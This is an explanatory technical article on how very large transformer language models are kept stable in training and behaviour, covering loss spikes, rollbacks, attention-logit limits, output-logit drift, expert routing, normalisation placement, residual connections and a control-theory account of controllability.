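# Architectural measures for the stability of frontier-scale AI models

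## What stability means in a very large model

Architectural measures for stability are design changes meant to make a very large neural network train without failures, behave predictably or stay under human control. These networks are mostly large language models, which have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters) and learn from text to predict what comes next. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Engineers and safety researchers often mean different things by "stable", and a change that improves one kind of stability may not improve another.

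### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models (*Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The easiest way to see where a transformer can go wrong is to follow a single token, the word or word fragment it uses as its unit of text. The example sizes come from the 375-billion-parameter model that the K2 Team released with its training logs (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

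That model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. An embedding table maps each token to a vector of 6,144 numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each block of the network takes the vector $x$ and returns $x + f(x)$, where $f$ is the function the block computes, so the contributions of all 61 layers add up in the same 6,144 numbers.

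Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, tokens exchange information. Learned matrices compute three smaller vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The block compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k$ of each token up to that point, and the result is the attention logit

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key, here 128. A function called softmax exponentiates these raw scores and divides by their sum, which turns them into proportions that add up to 1. The block then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. Because of the exponential, a logit that exceeds another by 10 gets about 22,000 times its weight. The K2 model runs 48 such comparisons, or heads, side by side in every layer.

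The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies again to return to the original width. Most current designs also normalise the vector before each block reads it. The K2 flagship divides every element by the root mean square of all the elements:

$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i^2 + \epsilon}},$$

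with $d$ the width of the vector and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. However large the residual stream has grown, the block receives an input of standard size. The numbers that the network computes along the way, in any of these steps, are its activations.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each of the 250,624 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) uses the example "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other token. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

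### How the parameters get their values

Training compares these probabilities with real text. The loss measures the model's prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. The K2 flagship's loss averaged 0.88 near the end of its first training phase, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%. The gradient is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a parameter update, and the learning rate sets the size of that update. The K2 flagship went through 450,000 updates, each on about 34 million tokens.

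In a mixture of experts, many subnetworks replace the single feed-forward block, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The K2 flagship has 192 such experts in most layers. It picks 8 for each token, plus one that processes every token, so it uses only about 23 billion parameters per token. A chain of thought is text in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The computation inside the layers leaves no such text, and researchers call the longest unreadable stretch of this computation the model's opaque serial depth.

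### Four properties under one name

A training run is stable when its loss falls without spikes and training does not collapse. Loss spikes are sudden jumps in the loss that can begin when numbers inside the network grow out of range. After a bad spike, engineers usually do a rollback, which means reloading a copy of the model saved before the spike and continuing from there.

Predictability is about whether small runs can be used to forecast how a large one will behave. The K2 Team found in small experiments that the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of active parameters, and used that rule to set the learning rate for its large runs. It then trained four of its models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. After the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided. Yet the 7-billion-parameter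 model needed 43 rollbacks, while the 3.7-billion-parameter model needed one. The curves don't show this difference because they leave out the training discarded in rollbacks, so an accurate forecast of the loss doesn't mean that a run will need few rollbacks.

Behavioural stability means that the finished model's behaviour does not change sharply with small or irrelevant changes in input or setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured several aspects of it in 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Working as agents that used tools over many steps, the models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency $p$, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model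 that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five equivalent ways and compared accuracy before and after.

Consistency was low even with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rewording still hurt many models, though the newest coped somewhat better. Oddly, most of the models handled injected tool failures well. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid capability gains. The study used two benchmarks and one software harness for each, so the exact scores may not carry over, but researchers have documented sensitivity to wording for years. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and the worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

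Repeatable output is not enough to show that a model is stable. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical gene data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models returned nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but a substantially different one after a small change in wording. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the shift. A stable model can also be wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, its tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among its answers. A model that makes the same mistake every time has zero variance, but its bias remains.

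A model that trained stably may still behave unstably. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) reports training a 196-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 17.2 trillion tokens with one brief loss spike. It also warns that the model may become less stable when its inputs shift, typically in highly specialised domains or long conversations. The model may then repeat its reasoning, mix languages, or lose track of the time and of its own identity. The paper gives no rate for these failures, which may stem from later stages of training. They are still a good reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as evidence of how a model will behave.

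The remaining property is controllability, which is whether people can get the model to do what they want. Users steer it mainly through prompts, but overseers need more than prompts. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the properties that evaluators should measure.

### Controllability and calibration

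Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, gave controllability an exact form. The team, from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, borrowed its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. A conversation starts from an opening text $x_0$. The user supplies inputs $u_0, u_1, \ldots$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and a scoring function measures some attribute $y$ of each reply, such as its length or formality. The reachable set after $t$ turns holds every value that some sequence of inputs can produce:

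$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \ldots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}.$$

A model is controllable on a set of target values $\mathcal{Y}'$ if, for some $t$, this reachable set equals $\mathcal{Y}'$ for every opening $x_0$. A controllable model may still be uncalibrated, meaning that its output doesn't match the request. For example, a shower may be able to run at any temperature but not run at the one set on the dial.

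Nobody can try every prompt, so the team samples. Suppose an attribute has $N$ possible values, the tester ignores values that turn up with probability below $p$, and accepts a chance $\delta$ of missing one of the rest. Then

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples are enough for one opening. With ten values and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, that makes 104. The bound assumes nothing about the inside of the model. The team then repeats the procedure over many openings and, in its experiments, counts a value as controllable if at least 90% of openings can reach it.

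The results below come from three small language models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) and several image generators, including FLUX-s and SDXL. The tasks were deliberately simple. The language models had five worked examples in the prompt and up to five turns, with feedback after each failed attempt.

| Task | Reach | Match to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Text formality, 0 to 1 | Full for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, not for SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B best, with a median error of 0.09 |
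| An even or an odd number | Full for Qwen3-4B only | Perfect for Qwen3-4B, high on average for SmolLM3-3B |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Gemma3-4B best, at 80% of lengths | Generally close for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 | Gemma3-4B 61%, SmolLM3-3B 18%, Qwen3-4B 7% | Varied widely with the opening |
| Image with 0 to 20 objects | Varied with the kind of object | FLUX-s best, with a median error of 3.5 objects |
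| Object at a given position | Full for FLUX-s | Poor; objects drifted to the centre |
| Image saturation, 0 to 100% | Full for FLUX-s and SDXL | Correlation with the request below 0.1 |

In saturation, the output does not correspond to the requested setting. SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite failure when asked for even or odd numbers. It usually complied, but from too many openings it could not produce both kinds of number, and an average hides that. Feedback did not reliably help. Models that were told a text was too informal, and by how much, often overshot and made it too formal.

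Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reach on the formality task kept growing with size, while calibration improved mostly among the smallest models. Without worked examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. The K2 flagship is about 27 times the size of the largest model tested. The trend gives some reason to expect better results from frontier models, but it does not justify applying the measured failure rates to them. Cheng and colleagues also limit their guarantees to the prompts, openings and scoring function of each test.

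For an overseer, a larger reachable set (the outputs that prompts can drive a model to produce) can be a defect, because it may include dangerous outputs. The same mathematics can be applied by dividing outputs into a safe and an unsafe region, and the hope is that no prompt can reach the unsafe one.

### What counts as a design measure

A design measure changes a model's structure or how its parts compute. A training method changes how engineers arrive at the parameters. An external safeguard, such as an output filter or a rule requiring human approval for certain actions, operates outside the finished model. A practical test for a design measure is whether the change is still part of the computation when the trained network runs alone.

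When their largest models became unstable, DeepSeek's engineers used one design measure and one training method. Each expert multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, and the engineers limited one copy to values between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. This is a design measure because it changes the function the network computes. The second remedy, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts using slightly older parameters than the rest of the network. The system switches it on after a loss spike and later returns to normal training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it adds about 20% to running time while active. It is a training method because the finished model routes tokens in the ordinary way.

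Weight clipping is a borderline case between design measures and training methods. The StepFun Team saw the outputs of a few experts in the deepest layers grow explosively while the loss looked normal, and tried two remedies. Activation clipping, which cuts off extreme activations inside the expert as it computes, is plainly a design measure. Weight clipping takes a saved copy of the model and shrinks any weight matrix $W$ whose largest output exceeded a threshold $\tau$, multiplying it by $\tau / \max_x \lVert Wx \rVert$. This changes the network's weights, but it leaves the layer's formula the same and nothing stops later updates from undoing the correction, so it is a training method. The difference mattered in practice, since weight clipping only delayed the explosive growth while activation clipping kept it under control.

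### Why scale matters

Large training runs involve many updates, and any of them can go wrong. DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which takes at least about 350,000 updates. A failure also wastes more work in a large run. The K2 flagship's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 updates, or about 141 billion tokens of training. The StepFun run used 4,096 processors at once, so losing one day would waste 4,096 processor-days.

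Such costs leave little room for careful diagnosis. In the first runs of Arcee's model Trinity Large, the loss fell as expected and the experts shared the load evenly, but then the routing drifted and experts collapsed. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), single corrections failed, and the engineers, short of time, made six changes at once. Because of a bug, the training code applied one of the six incorrectly. Making all the changes together may be the right choice for a company with a deadline, but it makes it very hard to learn which change mattered.

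Some faults do not appear in small models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports no loss spikes in chemistry models with fewer than 10 layers, and more frequent spikes as depth increased. Width adds another risk, because the normalisation formula above limits each element to at most $\sqrt{d}$, so a single element can stand out further in a wider network. This limit is about 39 in the smallest K2 model and 78 in the flagship. In its first phase, the flagship needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 updates, compared with at most 1.2 for four of the five smaller K2 models. Size does not fully explain instability, though. The fifth smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, needed 3.9, while the 32- and 36-billion-parameter models trained steadily.

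## Keeping attention scores and activations within range

Training runs often fail because values inside the network, such as attention logits, keep growing. Each logit is a scaled dot product of a query and a key, so if both vectors double in length, the logit quadruples. Normalising the input to the attention block does not prevent this, because the learned matrices that produce the queries and keys can still grow.

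Suppose a token can attend to three others, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the logits grow tenfold, to 20, 10 and 0, the first token gets 99.995% of the weight.

The network can then hardly learn to attend to anything else. A token's attention weight $p$ changes with its logit at the rate $p(1-p)$. For the first token, this rate is 0.22 with the original logits and 0.000045 with the larger ones, about 5,000 times smaller. The gradient that would correct a bad choice shrinks by a similar factor.

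Large numbers also lose precision. Most large runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4, so 599 and 601 both become 600. If these were attention logits, softmax would give the larger one 7.4 times the weight of the smaller, but after rounding it gives them equal weight.

### The spike record of two large runs

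The loss always fluctuates, and its normal level falls during training, so counting spikes requires a definition. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, compares each loss $y_t$ with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over the most recent 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the typical distance of recent losses from that median. The constant makes $z_t$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. Any update with $z_t$ above 5 counts as a spike. For its newer models, the team grouped neighbouring spikes into episodes. An episode ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three updates. The team also counted episodes on branches it later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

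In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the 375-billion-parameter flagship they kept coming, as the counts in *K2-Horizon* show:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 210,000 | 240,000 |
| Spike episodes in the final model's history | 83 | 71 |
| Spike episodes on discarded branches | 184 | 38 |
| Share of episodes in the first 40% of the phase | 49% | 62% |
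| Rollbacks | 29 | 11 |

The team suspects the learning rate. K2-V2's learning rate fell gradually from early in the run, while the flagship's stayed at its peak throughout both phases. The one K2-Horizon model with a falling learning rate had 91% of its episodes in the first 40% of training, which is consistent with this explanation. But it was also the smallest model and trained on far less text. Evidence from the flagship's next training stage, which mostly used lower learning rates, is mixed. That stage had few spikes, most of them marginal, but it needed three rollbacks in 57,000 updates, about the same rate as in phase 2.

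Half of the phase 1 spikes in the final model's history lasted four updates or fewer, but the median spike peaked at a $z$ of about 17 and the largest at about 950. The K2-V2 team let narrow spikes pass and reloaded a checkpoint only after wide spikes, which sometimes hurt the model's later test results. The flagship's monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes. The normal loss in phase 1 was about 0.9, and the monitor restarted the run if ten losses in a row exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2.

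Restarting from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 updates back, did not always get the run past a loss spike. The loss jumped near update 199,540 of phase 1, and five of the six attempts that reached that point again spiked at nearly the same place. Restarting from update 196,000 got the run past it. The problem returned near update 200,520, where the system restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback worked. The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer. The episode suggests that the cause of a spike can already be present in a checkpoint that looks healthy.

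Engineers also watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, but it gave almost no warning of spikes. A norm one standard deviation above normal (on a logarithmic scale) in the last ten updates nearly doubled the odds of a spike, while a high norm 11 to 100 updates earlier had no measurable effect. The team thinks the late rise may just be the start of the spike.

Some disturbances also do not appear in the loss. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, was down by about 28 percentage points with no loss spike. Accuracy had recovered by the next checkpoint tested.

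### Competing explanations

In 2026, researchers proposed several causes of loss spikes and tested them on models hundreds of times smaller than the flagship. For *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found two separate problems.

One cause of the spikes was the lack of a gain, a learned multiplier for each element of the vector. Many designs apply one after normalisation, but some leave it out. In five pairs of 162-million-parameter models that differed only in this respect, adding gains greatly reduced the fast spikes from which a run recovers. Skipping the batches of text that set off a spike only postponed the next one, which fits the K2 flagship's repeated failures. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but made the model learn less well.

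Even with gains, some runs looked stable for most of training and then got steadily worse. The researchers traced this to rounding in the output layer, which computes the final token scores (output logits). Adding the same constant to all the output logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a drift in their average would be harmless in exact arithmetic. The standard optimizer, AdamW, causes such a drift because it rescales each parameter's update separately. In BF16, rounding error grows with the size of the logits, so the drift eventually obscures the small differences between them that determine the prediction.

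To test this, the team trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens with three levels of precision in the output layer. Runs that used BF16 throughout that layer failed first. Runs with the usual mixture of BF16 and the 32-bit format FP32 failed later, and runs with FP32 throughout stayed stable for all five random seeds. The same kind of failure appeared in 404-million-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens. The learning rate in the precision test was 0.1, about 700 times the K2 flagship's. Small models tolerate higher rates, but the researchers caution that their findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

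*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a different rounding error. The team trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for fast attention. Training was stable for 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 higher than in a run with FP32 attention. When the team froze the model and recomputed the attention gradients of two of its 24 layers in FP32, the gradient norm fell more than a hundredfold.

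In exact arithmetic, the gradients for one token's attention logits add up to zero. Rounding them to BF16 leaves a small remainder, which the backward pass multiplies by the average key. When the keys are large, as they can be late in training, the resulting error can outweigh the true gradient. The error then pushes the logits up further, while the keys grow and make the error larger. Large logits can therefore result from rounding error as well as cause training to fail.

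An existing partial fix stopped the explosion, and training looked stable to the end, but typical attention scores in the two affected layers still reached 40,000 to 50,000. With accurate gradients, they stayed under 10 in the same model. The team's own correction removes the remaining error. Training with it reached the same final loss as FP32 attention, and each step took 4.7% longer. The K2 flagship also used a version of FlashAttention in BF16, so the same error is possible there, though its spike record is not enough to confirm it.

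The third explanation involves weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If a normalisation follows a layer, shrinking that layer's weights does not change its normalised output, so nothing in the loss counteracts the decay. But the loss surface becomes more sharply curved. Halving the weights quadruples the curvature, so the same learning rate can suddenly be too large. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derived a minimum size for such a group of weights $u$:

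$$\lVert u \rVert \ge \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the curvature multiplied by $\lVert u \rVert^2$, a product that does not change when the weights shrink. Below this size, plain gradient descent becomes unstable.

A 187-million-parameter transformer trained on 100 billion tokens had more spikes as weight decay rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The image network ResNet-50 behaved the same way. In small networks that classified handwritten digits, strong decay caused such spikes only when the network used normalisation. The flagship's weight decay was 0.073, so the two nonzero settings in the transformer test were about 7 and 14 times as strong.

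Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found the opposite, that weight decay delayed the late failures in their models. The two results may be compatible, because no normalisation follows the output layer, so shrinking its weights does make the output logits smaller.

At a much larger scale, DeepSeek's engineers consistently traced spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. *DeepSeek-V4* does not fully explain why. These explanations can all be true of different runs, and the small experiments do not show which one explains the K2 flagship's spikes.

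### Limiting attention scores

The most direct remedy is to normalise each query and key just before comparing them, known as QK-norm. The logit becomes

$$\gamma\,\frac{\hat q \cdot \hat k}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \hat q = \frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}, \quad \hat k = \frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)},$$

where RMS is the root mean square and $\gamma$ is a gain. Each normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the product $\hat q \cdot \hat k$ is at most $d_k$. With a gain of 1, the logit therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is about 11.3 for vectors of 128 numbers. This still allows very sharp attention. A token at 11.3 would get almost 7 billion times the weight of one at −11.3. The gain is usually learned, so the limit can also move during training.

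Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, saw loss spikes with no recovery in two designs that lacked the usual encoding of word order. Each model had about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. In the design they studied more closely, the spikes recurred with different random seeds. A learning rate ten times lower led to a higher final loss, and one ten times higher made the spikes appear earlier. QK-norm removed the spikes in both designs, but so did encoding word order in a small part of each query and key. The result is clear for these unusual models but is weaker evidence about standard ones.

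QK-norm seems to have few drawbacks. When Grigorev (2026) added it to a 70-million-parameter model in *IMU-1*, the training loss fell by 0.6%. It requires extra computation in every head, and Grigorev built this computation into the attention program to save time. But QK-norm protects only attention. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues used it in all their runs and still saw spikes from the output layer.

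QK-clip is a training method, like weight clipping, that rescales the query and key weights without changing the attention formula. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used it to train its model Kimi K2 in 2025. In the basic form, the training system records the largest attention logit $S_{\max}$ in each head. If this exceeds a limit $\tau$, the system multiplies the query and key matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/S_{\max}}$ each after the update. For example, if the limit is 100 and the largest logit is 400, the system halves both matrices, and the same input would then give a logit of 100.

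Kimi K2's developers combined QK-clip with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon writes the accumulated gradient as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of its separate directions, and sets all the strengths to about 1. Weak directions then get updates as large as strong ones. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial to each strength $s$:

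$$s \rightarrow as + bs^3 + cs^5.$$

DeepSeek runs eight rounds with coefficients that raise small strengths quickly, then two rounds with $(a,b,c) = (2, -1.5, 0.5)$, which settle them at 1. DeepSeek reports faster learning and better stability. In Grigorev's training, a variant with seven rounds added about 3% overhead compared with AdamW.

Muon can also make attention logits grow, which is the problem QK-clip is meant to solve. This happened during the training of Motif 3, and its developers adopted QK-clip in response. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that one version of the rule repeatedly shrank a shared key matrix faster than training could restore it, until its weights approached zero. QK-clip also requires collecting the largest logits from all processors. DeepSeek uses Muon without QK-clip because its attention design allows it to normalise queries and keys directly.

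Gated attention addresses a related weakness of softmax. The attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful still has to put its weight somewhere. It often goes to the first few tokens whatever they mean, a pattern known as an attention sink. A gate can turn the head's output down instead:

$$\text{output} = \text{attention} \odot \sigma(xW + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function with values between 0 and 1 and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such gates, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sinks. These included 1.7-billion-parameter models and mixtures of experts. In Grigorev's small model, a simpler gate with one value per head lowered the loss by only 0.05%, so it did no harm but barely helped on its own.

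The K2 Team's 36-billion-parameter model uses a gate that can exceed 1, so that it can amplify a head as well as weaken it. This removes the fixed upper limit on the gate's value. The model trained steadily, but it also had other new parts, so this is not good evidence for the gate. DeepSeek instead adds a learned term to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head's weights add up to less than 1.

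### Controlling the output scores

A common remedy for drifting output logits is z-loss, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \log^2 \sum_i e^{z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\lambda$ is typically 0.0001. With the K2 flagship's vocabulary and all logits at zero, the penalty is about 0.015. If every logit rises by 100, the model's probabilities stay the same but the penalty rises to 1.26, more than the flagship's entire loss at the end of phase 1.

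Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues compared z-loss with two alternatives in 404-million-parameter models. One subtracts the average row of the output matrix from every row after each update. The other trains that matrix with a simpler optimizer, which does not cause the drift. All three made training more stable and added little computation. The simpler optimizer needs its own tuning, but it saves memory and gave a competitive final loss. At the highest learning rate, only it stayed stable, even after the team had tuned the other methods. Computing the output layer in FP32 also works, but it is slower and doubles the memory for the logits, often the largest set of activations in training.

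Google's Gemma 2 builds a limit on logits into the network with soft-capping, which replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$. With a cap $c$ of 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 100 becomes 29.9. No capped logit can exceed 30, but learning slows near the cap because the gradient shrinks. For an original logit of 100, only about 0.5% of the gradient gets through.

### Clamps, grouped normalisation and routers

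Feed-forward blocks can also produce extreme activations. Each expert in DeepSeek's model multiplies two projections of its input, and limiting both to 10 keeps every product below about 100. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this removed the extreme values without hurting performance, but gives no comparison figures. A value beyond a hard limit passes back no gradient, so a limit that is too tight would stop parts of the block from learning.

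The K2 Team tried to limit activations through normalisation. It split the vector into $k$ groups and normalised each one separately, which lowers the maximum size of an element from $\sqrt{d}$ to $\sqrt{d/k}$. *K2-Horizon* credits this with a substantial gain in stability, but the rollback record does not show it clearly. The 7-billion-parameter model had 43 rollbacks even though it used four groups and had the lowest limit of all six models, 32. The flagship, which had the most rollbacks relative to the length of its training run, did not use grouping.

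Routers need a different kind of control. An expert that gets more tokens also gets more training, which can make the router choose it even more often while other experts go unused. DeepSeek gives each expert a bias that affects how likely the router is to choose it. After each update, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, in steps of 0.001. DeepSeek also penalizes extreme imbalance within a single text, but gives this penalty a weight of only 0.0001 because it competes with the goal of predicting text well.

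Balancing alone did not stop DeepSeek's spikes, and rollbacks helped only temporarily, so the engineers added Anticipatory Routing. It routes using slightly older parameters, so extreme values in the current network cannot immediately change the routing and produce more extreme values. DeepSeek reports negligible overhead over the whole run and no loss in performance.

The optimizer can add to the difficulty, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026). In its first three expert layers, DeepSeek, which trains with Muon, assigns each token in the vocabulary to particular experts by a fixed rule rather than a learned choice. This assignment cannot collapse during training, but it ignores context, so a word with two meanings goes to the same experts whichever meaning is intended.

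## Keeping signals steady through many layers

Limits on attention scores and activations work inside a single block. Training can also fail if the signal in the residual stream grows or fades as it passes through dozens of blocks. Each block therefore has to read from the stream and add to it in a way that keeps the signal steady.

### Why deep networks need a direct path

Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep network often made it worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million labelled photographs. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the test images and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so memorisation was not the problem. A 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the others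 pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

As a remedy, the team had each small group of layers compute a correction $f(x)$ and add it to the input, giving $x + f(x)$. The layers then only have to push $f$ towards zero to pass the input on unchanged. These residual connections added no parameters and lowered the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed, ending at 27.88%. The team doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the original problem, since gradients in the plain networks had healthy sizes. It suspected very slow convergence but left the question open.

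A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, explained what the direct path does. If every block only adds to the stream, the stream at a deep block $L$ is the stream at an earlier block $l$ plus everything added in between:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} f_i(x_i).$$

The gradient of the loss $E$ then splits in the same way:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} f_i(x_i)\right).$$

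Because of the 1, the gradient at the end of the network reaches every earlier block unscaled. If each block instead multiplied the incoming stream by a factor $\lambda$, the 1 would become $\lambda^{L-l}$, which explodes or vanishes with depth unless $\lambda$ is 1.

A 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks classified small images with an error of 6.61% when the direct path was left unchanged. Halving the signal on that path at every block, which shrinks it by a factor of about $10^{16}$ over 54 blocks, left the error above 20%. Learned gates on the direct path also did worse, and came close (6.91%) only when they started almost fully open. The gated networks had enough flexibility to leave the path unchanged, but they were harder to train.

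### Where to put the normalisation

The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream after each addition, a design known as post-norm. Most current models use pre-norm, which normalises only the copy that the block reads:

$$\text{post-norm: } x \rightarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \rightarrow x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

Post-norm rescales the signal on the direct path. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the factor as $1/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_o^2 + 2\sigma_{io}}$, where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_o$ are the standard deviations of the block's input and output and $\sigma_{io}$ is their covariance. If both standard deviations are 1 and the input and output are uncorrelated, each block multiplies the signal by about 0.71, which leaves about 3% of it after ten blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen similar harm in image networks, where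 normalising after the addition raised the error from 6.61% to 8.17%.

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that pre-norm transformers start training with gradients that neither explode nor vanish. Post-norm transformers needed warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that gradients near the output are large at the start of training. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also describes a competing explanation, the amplification effect, in which a post-norm network depends more heavily on what its blocks compute, so its output shifts more when the parameters change. Vanishing gradients are at most part of the answer, because *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) found them in the post-norm decoder, the half of the original transformer that generates text, but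 not in the encoder, the half that processes the input.

Pre-norm also has a drawback. Nothing shrinks the stream, so it keeps growing as blocks add to it, and each new contribution matters less. If 100 blocks have added unrelated outputs of equal size, the stream is about ten times as large as any one output, and the next block changes it by only about a tenth. Consecutive blocks therefore receive nearly the same input. Zhu and colleagues found very similar inputs in neighbouring layers of a pre-norm model with a billion parameters. Later blocks' contributions also dilute early information.

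### Widening the stream

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues developed at ByteDance, try to avoid both problems by giving each token several parallel streams, usually four. The blocks stay the same size. If the network has $n$ streams of width $C$, they form a matrix $X_l$ with $n$ rows and $C$ columns. Each block works in three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{read:}\quad & u_l = r_l^\top X_l \\
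\text{compute:}\quad & o_l = f_l(u_l) \\
\text{mix and write:}\quad & X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\, o_l
\end{aligned}$$

The $n$ read weights in $r_l$ combine the streams into one input of ordinary width. The $n$ write weights in $w_l$ determine how much of the output goes to each stream. The $n \times n$ matrix $M_l$ mixes the streams. In the dynamic version, the network computes part of each weight from the current token, so different tokens can use different connections. The weights start at values that make the network behave exactly like a pre-norm transformer.

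In billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, four streams lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.811 to 2.781. Eight streams lowered it barely further, to 2.778, and a single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary design. A 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with hyper-connections learned 1.8 times as fast as its ordinary counterpart. Zhu and colleagues saw no loss spikes in any of their billion-parameter runs with dynamic hyper-connections.

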